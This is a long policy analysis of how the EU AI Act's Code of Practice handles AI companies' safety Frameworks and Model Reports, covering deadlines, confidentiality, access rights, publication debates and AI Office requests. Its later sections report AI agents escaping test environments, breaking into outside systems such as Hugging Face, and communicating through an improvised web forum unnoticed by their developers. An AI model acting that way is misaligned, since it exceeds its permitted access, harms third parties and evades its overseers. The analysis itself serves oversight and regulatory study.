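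One practical reason not to require the full report earlier is that the most useful tests are those on the version customers will receive, and a company may finish them only days before release. A compulsory review period would delay every release, including minor ones that add little risk. This argument is weaker for the first release of a company's most powerful model, because a few weeks' delay would do little harm compared with the harm a serious mistake could cause. The Code still applies the same timetable to these releases as to minor ones.

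A company also has some control over when its deadlines start. The glossary counts a document as "confirmed" once it has received the approvals required under "the applicable governance procedures", which are the company's own. The first Framework has a fixed outer limit, but later updates do not. Suppose staff at the invented company finish a revised Framework on 10 May and the board committee that must approve it next meets on 30 June. The five business days then end on 7 July, eight weeks after the text was ready. The company would have to show that this was not an "undue delay", a phrase the Code does not define.

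### Models used only inside the company

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites a 2026 METR estimate that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. The most capable models may therefore be in use before any Model Report on them is due. Whether the Act allows this depends on what "placing on the market" means.

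Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use "on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. The European Commission also counts internal use that is essential to a product for others or that affects people's rights in the Union. This might cover a company whose engineers use an unreleased model to write its chatbot's code, but probably not one that uses a model only to search its own archives.

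Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal models. One argument that it doesn't is that the Act applies to models only once they are on the market, whereas it applies to AI systems once a provider places them on the market or "puts them into service", which expressly includes the provider's own use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

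On the other side, Pistillo notes that business use could count as commercial activity, but concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and nearly erases the difference between the two phrases. A stronger argument rests on recital 97 of the Act, under which a provider that builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market. Companies rarely use a bare model internally. They turn it into a system, such as a coding agent, by giving it tools, data and permissions. If this argument is right, most internal use in the EU would count.

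The Act also exempts models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because the Act treats product-oriented research separately. The exemption might cover a small model that a laboratory trains to deceive in order to study deception, but would be harder to apply to a general model that helps a company build its next product.

The choice between these readings could change the invented company's dates. Suppose engineers in its Paris office start using the model on 1 February to write code for a product it sells. If that counts as placing the model on the market, the Model Report is due that day instead of 1 March, and the company must confirm its Framework by 18 January. If the engineers work in San Francisco, the answer is even less certain, because nobody has settled what use "on the Union market" means for a company's own staff. The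 Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

Even if internal use does not count, a signatory must assess and reduce a model's risks during development if it intends to release the model. The AI Office would learn of any internal use when the Model Report arrived. By then, the model might already have been used to help build its successor.

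## Who may read the full documents, and the arguments over secrecy

Under the Code, companies send their full Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office. They do not have to share them with anyone else, but they may, and the Code even accepts a public link as a way to deliver a Model Report. The secrecy rules bind the officials who receive the documents. If a company keeps a document private, an outsider needs a legal route through the Office to read it.

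### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, the national market surveillance authorities that check products in each member state, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation" to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in their work (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). The article has applied since 2 August 2025, a year before most of the Act.

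The European Commission's *Recital 167* page lists the interests that confidentiality protects: trade secrets and other business information, the effective implementation of the Act, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. Trade secrets belong to the companies, but the other interests are mostly public. The Office could, for instance, refuse to reveal which tests it planned to repeat if it suspected that a company had understated a model's hacking ability.

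According to activeMind.legal's *Article 78*, the protection of trade secrets does not apply in the cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive. These include journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest.

Article 78 also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, secure it, and delete it when they no longer need it. The Office might therefore have to delete the Model Report on a model that a company withdrew years ago, and a historian could then no longer ask the Office for it.

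Recital (d) of the safety chapter applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act to everything that signatories send the Office under the chapter. Article 55 already applies those rules to information that the Office obtains under it, so the recital mainly removes doubt about documents that companies send voluntarily.

In *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025), the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues that Article 78 favours companies too much, because regulators must show that they strictly need a document, while a company can often obstruct them merely by calling it confidential. He was making a prediction, since the Commission had no enforcement powers over model providers when he wrote. His objection applies poorly to signatories, which have promised to send the Framework unredacted without waiting for a request. It has more force for a company such as Meta, which has not signed.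 The Commission would have to ask Meta for each document, and Meta could dispute whether the Commission needed it, although a refusal could lead to a fine.

The Code allows a developer to redact a Model Report only where national security laws require it, but it does not limit this exception to European laws. An American developer that works with a US government department to test its models' knowledge of nuclear weapons might have to withhold classified questions and answers. The Code also does not define "national security laws", so a company could argue that the term covers export controls, which restrict the transfer of technical information abroad. The AI Office would then have to judge whether a foreign law protects a passage that the Office cannot see.

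### Who can see the documents

Five groups of officials and experts have a possible route to the texts.

| Reader | Legal route | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office staff | Measures 1.4 and 7.7 of the Code; formal requests under Article 91 of the Act | Article 78 |
| Experts appointed by the Commission | Article 92, on evaluating models | The expert's task |
| Scientific Panel | Articles 68 and 91 | The panel must justify its request |
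| National authorities | Articles 75 and 88 | Need for the information in their own work |
| Regulators outside the EU | Article 78 | A confidentiality agreement |

Under Article 92, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf if the documents it requested were insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The article provides for access to the model but does not mention Model Reports. However, an expert could hardly check a company's tests of its model's hacking ability without the company's account of them, and Article 78 requires any expert who receives that account to keep it confidential.

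The Scientific Panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Under Article 91, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel's work requires it. For example, if a panel member read that a new model had helped criminals hack hospitals, the panel could ask for the company's evidence on hacking before deciding whether to raise an alert. If the Office already has that evidence in a Model Report, it doesn't need to ask the company again. The Act requires panel members to keep what they learn confidential.

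Article 75 gives national authorities a narrower route. An authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for it. Within 30 days, the Office must supply whatever it considers relevant. For example, a French authority investigating a recruitment tool might learn how the model inside it performs in French, but it would have little claim to the results of tests for biological weapons risks. The route will matter more once the postponed requirements for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027.

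It is less clear whether national authorities can obtain a whole Model Report. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentioned requests on behalf of national authorities, but only for the technical documentation that every model provider keeps. Its commitment on Model Reports named only the AI Office. Article 75 is broad enough to cover a Model Report, but the Office decides what is relevant. Signatories do send reports of serious incidents directly to national authorities, where applicable.

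The last paragraph of Article 78 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately. The exchange must be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements. It's doubtful whether this covers the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not regulate companies.

### Asking for a document under Regulation 1049/2001

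EU citizens, and people and organisations based in the EU, have a right to ask for a Framework or Model Report under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission may also grant requests from others. The law covers documents the Commission received from companies as well as those it wrote. Applicants don't have to give a reason.

The Commission has 15 working days to answer a request for access and may take another 15 in exceptional cases. An applicant who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and can then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the EU's General Court.

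Three of the law's exceptions are especially relevant to these documents:

- **Public security.** The Commission must refuse if release would harm public security, however strong the public interest in the document. This could protect a passage on how testers got a model to help with a nerve agent.
- **Commercial interests.** The Commission must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, including its intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest. This could protect an unreleased model's architecture.
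- **Inspections, investigations and audits.** The Commission must refuse if release would undermine their purpose, again unless there is an overriding public interest. This could protect a report that the Office is checking for omissions.

If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. It must also consult the company unless the document clearly should or should not be released.

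The Court of Justice has allowed some kinds of company documents to be withheld more easily than others. When the German energy company EnBW asked for the file of a cartel case, the Court ruled in 2014 that the Commission could presume, without examining each document, that releasing such files would harm commercial interests and investigations. In 2020, however, the Court upheld a decision by the European Medicines Agency to release a clinical study report over the objections of the manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics, which had not shown specifically how release would harm it.

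A Model Report resembles a clinical study report, because both contain a company's evidence that its product is safe enough. But the European Commission had already decided whether to authorise the drug, based on the agency's assessment. Nobody makes such a decision about a model, and the AI Office supervises it for as long as it is on the market. The Commission could therefore argue that releasing a report would always interfere with its supervision. If the courts accepted that argument, the exception could protect almost every current report. A Framework would be harder to withhold in full, because its definitions of danger and allocation of responsibility contain little that an attacker could use.

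No request for access to a Framework or a Model Report appears to be public, nor does any Commission decision on such a request. This is only weak evidence that nobody has asked, because applicants can write to the Commission directly and need not publish the reply.

A researcher's request about the drafting of the Code shows how long the procedure can take. The Commission registered it on 8 December 2025 and set a deadline of 8 January, then extended the deadline to 29 January and missed that too. On 10 February it asked the researcher to narrow the request to 15 documents. He had asked for many submissions from participants, so a request for one Model Report should be easier to handle, but the Commission would probably have to consult the company about a long technical text.

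### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell the AI Office things that a Model Report omits. If a company ran ten tests and reported only the eight that went well, the report might look complete to an official, but the engineer who ran the other two would know it wasn't.

In the third draft of the Code, a separate commitment covered workers who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks. Signatories would have promised not to retaliate against them and to tell workers every year about an AI Office mailbox for these reports, if the Office created one. The final Code lists non-retaliation in Measure 8.3 as one of several examples of a healthy risk culture. A company could therefore argue that it satisfies the measure in other ways, such as by surveying staff and acting on internal complaints. The final wording covers more people, though, because it includes anyone who learned the information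 through work for the company, such as a contractor.

The final Code does not mention the mailbox, but the AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects reports about breaches of the law, while the Code's example covers information about systemic risks even if nobody has broken a law.

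The directive gives people who go to the press protection only in limited circumstances, for instance when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. An employee who gave a Model Report to a newspaper would usually have weaker legal protection than one who took the same concerns to the Office.

### How the publication clause changed

Under Commitment II.16 of the third draft of the Code, from March 2025, signatories were to publish information relevant to public understanding of their models' systemic risks where publication was necessary to assess and reduce those risks. The details were left to a separate measure. The final Code still calls for publication only where necessary, but it no longer mentions public understanding. It calls instead for summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports, without the sensitive material.

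The publication clause in the text of 10 July 2025 is stronger than some people had expected a week earlier. On 3 July, the Commission presented the main changes to participants in the drafting. In a joint letter the next day, the European Writers' Council, SaferAI, The Future Society and others wrote that the Commission had announced the deletion of the public transparency provisions because these had no legal basis in the Act.

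Either the drafters restored part of what they had removed, or the Commission had deleted only a stronger version. *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex of an appeal from civil society groups and academics, describes the measures as "limited", which fits the second explanation better.

Members of the European Parliament also objected. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that a cross-party group had sent the Commission written questions about the last-minute removal of public transparency and the weakening of other provisions. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak among the critics. They complained that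 the Commission had not consulted Parliament about the final draft, although most providers had reportedly received the full text. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, Benifei and McNamara later acknowledged that lobbying had influenced the drafting, but thought the result balanced the demands of industry and civil society, including on transparency.

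None of these accounts identifies who asked for the change. Companies had opportunities to ask for it. *GPAI Code of Practice*, by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, says that several closed workshops with model providers followed the open rounds of feedback. The clearest industry document on the third draft is *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register. It contains objections to many provisions, including compulsory external testing and the reporting of near misses, but no request to remove the commitment to publish.

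The only known official reason for not requiring publication is the lack of a legal basis. The signatories of the July letter disputed this. They cited the Act's aim of promoting trustworthy AI, its provisions on public knowledge of AI, and Article 56, under which codes of practice should cover how companies manage and document systemic risks. They were wrong to cite Article 95, which concerns voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems, not codes of practice for models. Article 56 is more relevant, but it refers to documentation, not publication. When the legislators wanted providers to publish something, they said so, as with the summary of training content in Article 53.

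The final clause avoids much of this difficulty by asking companies to publish summaries where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, which ties publication to the duties in Article 55. The drawback for readers is that someone who wants a summary must show that publishing it would make people safer, since a general interest in being informed is not enough. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* leaves out this condition when it says that companies "must publish" the summaries.

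### The case for secrecy

Supporters of secrecy can argue that companies will be more candid if only the regulator reads what they write. In its 2011 *Pfleiderer* judgment, the Court of Justice accepted a similar argument, that companies might be less willing to confess to a cartel if people who wanted to sue them could read the confessions. An AI company could likewise fear that a sentence such as "users can bypass this filter in about one attempt in fifty" would be quoted in a lawsuit. The Code's drafters were aware of this kind of fear and wrote that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

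The comparison is imperfect because a cartel member confesses voluntarily to avoid a fine, whereas signatories have already promised to report the limitations of their safeguards. Still, the Code leaves companies much discretion over detail, and a cautious legal department could make a report almost useless without breaking a rule. This is a good reason to have a confidential version, but not to keep everything from the public, because a company can be frank in the full text and more guarded in a summary.

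Another reason for secrecy is that some of the information would help people cause harm. A Model Report may include the exact wording that made a model explain how to spread a pathogen, and publishing that before the company had fixed the problem would be reckless. The July letter did not address this risk. Its signatories called the extra cost of publication minor because the companies would already have written the documents, but this counts only the cost of preparing them. Their suggestion that companies might release the documents only on request would help little, because someone with bad intentions could also ask for them. The risk varies greatly between passages, and some details, such as the name of the committee that approved a release, would not help anyone build a weapon.

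Trade secrets are the concern companies raise most directly. The industry paper on the third draft objected to documenting how a model's architecture departs from the standard one, how the developer produces synthetic training data, and exactly how many data points it uses. It proposed that companies describe how their design choices affect a model's behaviour instead of the choices themselves, and give ranges instead of exact numbers.

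These objections applied even to confidential disclosure, because the companies would have given this information to the AI Office and not to the public. Gauci accepts that publication can expose a company to reverse engineering and unfair competition, but replies that confidential disclosure to an authority is different. EU courts already examine trade secrets under restricted access, for example by letting only named lawyers or experts see a file. This is a good answer for regulators, but it does not make it safe to publish the details of a new training method, and the July letter gave no reason why the public would need them.

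Another argument for secrecy is that the AI Office is an attractive target for spies, because it holds safety documents from several of the world's leading developers. Some of this information, such as a description of how a company protects its model weights, would be valuable even without the models. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect the data, and the Code provides for a secure delivery channel, but a skilled attacker could still succeed. This risk is a reason to limit how many people and offices hold the full texts. It is a weaker reason not to publish a summary, since attackers gain nothing by stealing public information.

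### The case for publication

Supporters of publication, including the signatories of the July letter, argue that systemic risks fall on people who never agreed to them and who can prepare only if they know about the danger. Suppose a company found that its new model could break into the control software of water utilities half the time. A utility that knew this could disconnect old equipment or repair it sooner. The AI Office could warn utilities privately, since Article 78 does not prevent authorities from issuing warnings, but it would first have to notice the problem and work out whom to warn. A published finding would also reach people the Office had not thought of.

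The Office has limited capacity. Gauci mentions regulators' scarce resources and the difficulty of examining modern AI systems. A small number of officials must assess test results in biology, hacking and machine learning, often for several models at once. Outside scientists could find mistakes that officials miss, such as a biology test whose answers are freely available online, which would make the score meaningless. But publication can't replace officials, because outside experts can't order a company to repeat a test, and many would choose to read about the best-known models.

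Publication would also let outsiders scrutinise the companies' judgement. Under the Code, each company decides how much risk is acceptable, and ALLAI objects strongly to leaving this to commercial actors. It wants companies to show what public benefit justifies releasing a model despite its risks. While the reasoning stays confidential, only the AI Office can challenge it. If it were published, an independent researcher could argue that a safety margin was too small, and the company would have to defend or change it. ALLAI welcomes the published summaries because they encourage companies to treat safety as a public commitment, but doubts that redacted or very general ones will make much difference.

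Finally, people outside the Office cannot compare companies unless the companies publish similar information. One company might require stronger safeguards once its model can do hacking work that would take an expert eight hours, while another waits until its model can do 40 hours' worth. If both Frameworks were public, customers and governments could ask the second company why its threshold is five times as high. The comparison could mislead, since the companies may use different tests, and a company that expected to be compared might choose tests that made it look cautious. The AI Office can see such differences now, but the Code does not require it to publish a comparison.

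These arguments mostly support publishing conclusions, definitions of danger and the main evidence, while the arguments for secrecy mostly concern working attacks, security measures and technical methods. So the two sides disagree less about the full texts than about who decides what to leave out. Under the Code, the company makes that decision first. Gauci cites a 2025 Court of Justice judgment on credit scoring, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, to argue that a company should not have the final say on what counts as a trade secret. That case concerned a person's right to an explanation of an automated decision, so it does not give the public a right to Model Reports. But the AI Office could apply the same principle by comparing a company's summary with the full text and asking it to justify each omission.

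Gauci also proposes secure rooms where independent specialists could examine confidential material, and a 30-day limit for companies to support their secrecy claims. These specialists could find flaws in a biology test without exposing its contents. However, they could not tell the water utility what they had read unless the rules let them publish a conclusion.

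## What is known about the documents sent since August 2025

Officials have confirmed that AI companies give the AI Office safety information. Most of their public statements concern companies' answers to formal requests, which the Office began sending in August 2026, or reports of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) broke into other organisations' computers. These documents are separate from the Framework and the Model Report, so they show that companies are in contact with the Office, but not that a particular company has delivered either text.

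The main reason to think companies have delivered the documents is the Code's timetable. A signatory that has released a new model with systemic risk since 2 August 2025 should have sent the Office both, and a large company would gain little from openly ignoring a promise to its regulator. Most of the leading signatories have therefore probably sent something. It is much less certain how complete the documents were, partly because of how the Commission treated the first year.

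### The good-faith year

The European Commission promised leniency towards new signatories, so the Office could have accepted an incomplete first attempt and asked for a better one. For example, a company might have sent a Model Report without the external evaluation it should have arranged, or a Framework that left out harmful manipulation.

The Commission's promise suits cybersecurity, the example it gave, better than it suits documents. A company may need many months to protect its model weights against skilled thieves, but it can write a Framework in weeks. A signatory that had sent no Framework by the summer of 2026 could not easily have blamed the Code's newness.

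Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel until the Commission's full powers arrived in August 2026. But the Commission did not announce the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). For the first ten months from August 2025, the Office had no panel to alert it, so it depended more heavily on what companies chose to tell it.

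Discussions in the Signatory Taskforce might show how signatories interpret a measure, but they would not be enough to confirm that a company had delivered its report.

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as the EU representative of model providers, calls the first year of supervision "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He treats the requests of August 2026 as the end of a grace period. That is his interpretation, since the Commission's promise has no end date, but from then on the companies had to answer specific questions by a deadline.

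### How many people read the documents

In June 2026, the Commission answered a question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, about how many officials worked on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

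Other counts are slightly lower. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36. In October, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, gave a total of around 125. Vacancies and different ways of counting temporary staff could explain some of the differences, but the Commission's answer to Parliament gives the most authoritative figure.

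The number 38 also appears in AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), which describes the EU as expanding the Office by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Soares found that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so the new staff were probably not available to read the replies to the first requests.

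The staffing answers do not include the number of Frameworks and Model Reports, which would show how heavy the workload is. If ten signatories each released two flagship models a year and updated each report once, the Office would receive 40 Model Reports and updates a year. About 40 specialists could read that many, but repeating the companies' tests would be much harder and would require access to the models. AFP reported that it took months for the EU to test Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, following US export control orders. An unnamed EU official admitted that the problem could recur.

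Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. She wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would match the Code, since those companies have to send the longest reports, but it would leave less time to check whether other companies should also be sending reports.

### The first formal requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, just over three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler gives this date and says the documents were titled "Simple request for information". A legal note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is probably the date of the announcement, because Virkkunen publicised the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. Mätzler's date is more reliable because his firm represents companies like those that received the requests.

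The word "simple" could mislead because, according to Mondaq, companies can leave "simple" requests about certain AI systems unanswered, but requests to model providers under Article 91 are binding.

The requests dealt with safety and with copyright. The copyright requests asked companies how they comply with EU copyright rules and told them to provide detailed summaries of their training data. The safety requests covered three subjects:

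- **Security.** The Office asked how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, adds that this included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
- **External evaluation.** The Office asked how companies use independent experts to test their models.
- **Monitoring.** The Office asked how companies keep track of the way people use a model once it is on the market.

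Virkkunen later described testing by external experts as an obligation under the AI Act. The Act's duty to evaluate models does not expressly require outside testers in every case. The explicit commitment to use them is in the Code, which allows exceptions, so a company could truthfully answer that it had used no external evaluator and still have kept its commitments.

#### Who received them

On 1 September, the Commission said it had sent requests to more than thirty companies. According to an AFP report on Boursorama, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the requests mainly concerned the safety and security of models, and copyright. He did not name the companies or their countries.

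The legal note on Mondaq applies the figure "more than 30" only to the copyright requests, which it says went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal compliance dialogues with the Office. The Commission's own figure covers both copyright and safety requests, so it does not mean that thirty companies had to answer questions about safety. Both accounts could be accurate, because "more than 30" has no upper limit. For example, 31 companies could have received copyright requests and eight others safety requests.

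In these statements, the Commission has not given a separate number for the safety requests. The number is probably much smaller than thirty, since few companies have models with systemic risk. Mätzler says providers of such models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

In an interview on 9 October reported by the German news agency dpa (2026), Virkkunen said that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, although it is unclear from the report whether these concerned safety or copyright. According to Constantin, she told the Scientific Panel the same day that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

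In November, Virkkunen spoke to four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes her as saying that the August request had gone to all the main AI companies, that all of them had replied, and that the Office was analysing the answers. That description would normally include Google, which has signed the Code, and Meta, which has not, but DN does not quote her naming either company.

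### Escaped agents and incident reports

The questions about secure test environments followed several incidents in 2026. In mid-July, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Google similarly disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

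OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but did not formally report an earlier incident involving RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download software. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, RubyGems stopped accepting new registrations for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 malicious files. In September, independent security researchers linked the episode to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI accepted that its agents had used the platform, but said they did so to reach the internet for harmless tasks. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

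A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that the Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

Soares says the Act required a report on the RubyGems incident, but the law is less definite. The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents", and Euractiv notes that it does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, since the one incident it is known to have reported was the gravest. OpenAI may also not have understood what its agents had done until the researchers published their findings, in which case the missing report would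 be evidence of poor monitoring more than of a decision to stay silent.

Herbosch, a member of the Scientific Panel, and Hannes Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that similar incidents in the future may fall outside the reporting duty. The attack may therefore not be a reliable precedent.

#### The questions in the autumn

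*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 14 October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises that report, says the Office sent its requests after deciding that documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Constantin repeats this claim but says her publication had not verified it.

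Virkkunen described a general request in August and, separately, specific questions about the incidents. She told the journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent the specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on the previous Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who said the Commission had approached both companies about the incidents in October. Both accounts could be right if the Office wrote more than once. Virkkunen's date for the formal questions deserves more weight because she gave it publicly and within days of the Office sending them.

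According to DN, the November questions covered how many incidents had occurred, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible, and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards. Virkkunen said companies had sent the Office incident reports but it still lacked a complete picture. She told the journalists that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

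That remark matters for the Model Reports because they depend on the same companies noticing and describing what their models do. If an agent leaves its test environment and nobody notices, the event will not appear in an incident report or in the company's account of the model's tendencies. Experts on the Scientific Panel also warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of a Euronews report. The panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

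#### Whether the Act covers these tests

The companies have an argument for declining to answer some of these questions. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing itself, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

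The Commission took a broader position on the duties, telling Soares that they apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The two positions are compatible if a company must manage risks throughout development but the Commission intervenes only after an effect in Europe. Under the official's narrower approach, though, the Commission might never have grounds to demand the records if an agent attacked only American companies during a test.

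In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the companies' replies.

### What officials and reporters say the Office has received

The table lists what the AI Office has and has not received, according to these statements. The last row is an inference from the Code.

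| Company | Document | Date | Who says so | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Incident report on Hugging Face | By September 2026 | Euractiv; Herbosch | Firm |
| OpenAI | Incident report on RubyGems | Not sent by 18 September 2026 | Commission spokesperson to Euractiv | Firm |
| OpenAI | Incident report on the German-language website | Not sent by 18 September 2026 | Euractiv | Fairly firm |
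| OpenAI and Anthropic | Unspecified documents supplied voluntarily | Before the formal requests | Euronews, according to Bot Mutiny and Constantin | Weak: second-hand, and the type of document is unclear |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Incident reports, number not given | By 9 November 2026 | Virkkunen, in ECO | Firm that the Office has some, but not which |
| All the main AI companies | Replies to the August request | By 9 November 2026 | Virkkunen, in DN | Firm, although she did not list the companies |
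| OpenAI and Anthropic | Replies to requests for information | By early December 2026 | Commission spokesperson to Bloomberg | Firm, but the replies may not cover the November questions |
| Unnamed providers | "Information" | By 6 October 2026 | Regnier, in The New Indian Express | Vague: he declined to give details |
| Signatories with new systemic-risk models | Framework and Model Report | Since August 2025 | Nobody: inferred from the Code | Likely, but not confirmed |

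The voluntary documents are the entry most likely to include Frameworks or Model Reports. Before August 2026, everything that companies sent was voluntary in the sense that the Commission could not fine them for refusing. Virkkunen said in her answer to Parliament that requests for information would become mandatory that month. "Voluntary" documents could therefore mean the texts promised under the Code, accounts of the July incidents, or notes about the changes to safety methods that the Commission was discussing with OpenAI and other developers in September.

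These official statements do not give the number of Frameworks or Model Reports the Office holds, the companies that sent them, or the dates they arrived. They also do not show how often companies used the 15-day delay, how many reports lacked an external evaluation, or whether the Office sent any back for improvement. The Commission could publish most of these numbers without revealing a trade secret. A statement such as "Nine companies have sent Frameworks, and two of 14 Model Reports arrived late" would not help an attacker.

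### What the requests imply about the reports

Two of the three safety subjects in the August requests, security and external evaluation, overlap with what a Model Report must contain. The third, monitoring, overlaps less, because a company writes its first report before customers have used the model. If the Office had had complete reports, it would already have known much of what it asked.

The Office might still have asked because some recipients, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed the Code and so never promised a report. If the Chinese recipients received the safety questions, the Office needed to ask them for information that signatories were supposed to volunteer. This does not directly explain the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed. But sending every developer of advanced models the same questions would have been simpler than writing separate ones for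 each signatory based on its reports.

The Office may also have wanted formal evidence, because the Commission's power to fine a company is clearer for a misleading reply to a request than for a misleading Model Report. Suppose a company's report said that outside experts had spent 20 business days testing its model for hacking ability, when they had spent only five. The Commission would have a much simpler case if the company repeated the claim in reply to a request. A request is also a step toward the Commission evaluating a model itself.

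The timing and breadth of the Office's questions fit this explanation. It sent them three weeks after it gained its powers, on three broad subjects, and apparently to many companies at once. An official who had found a gap in one company's biology tests would more likely have asked that company about biology. But the Office might have asked broad questions first to avoid revealing which gaps it had noticed.

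The companies' reports may have been thin. The best evidence is a Euronews claim that the Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents insufficient. The claim is plausible, because the Code often requires only "high level" descriptions and the Commission had promised to be lenient. But it comes from a press report, and if the documents were accounts of the July incidents, it is not evidence about the Model Reports. A company could omit the number of affected customers from an incident account and still write an excellent Model Report.

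If Mondaq is right, the Office sent copyright requests only to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined its informal dialogues, so cooperation seems to have spared the others a formal request. Cooperation did not prevent safety requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both received them, although Regnier said on 1 September that the Commission was "in close contact" with both companies. The Office may have considered their voluntary information inadequate, or it may have decided that safety was too important to rely on informal exchanges with anyone.

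The November questions are weaker evidence about the reports, because they concerned events that a Model Report might not cover. The Code requires a report by the time a model reaches the market, but a model can escape from a test months earlier. The incidents could still have required updates to the reports on released models. If the agent that attacked Hugging Face ran on models with abilities materially similar to those OpenAI was already selling, OpenAI should have considered whether its earlier justification still held.

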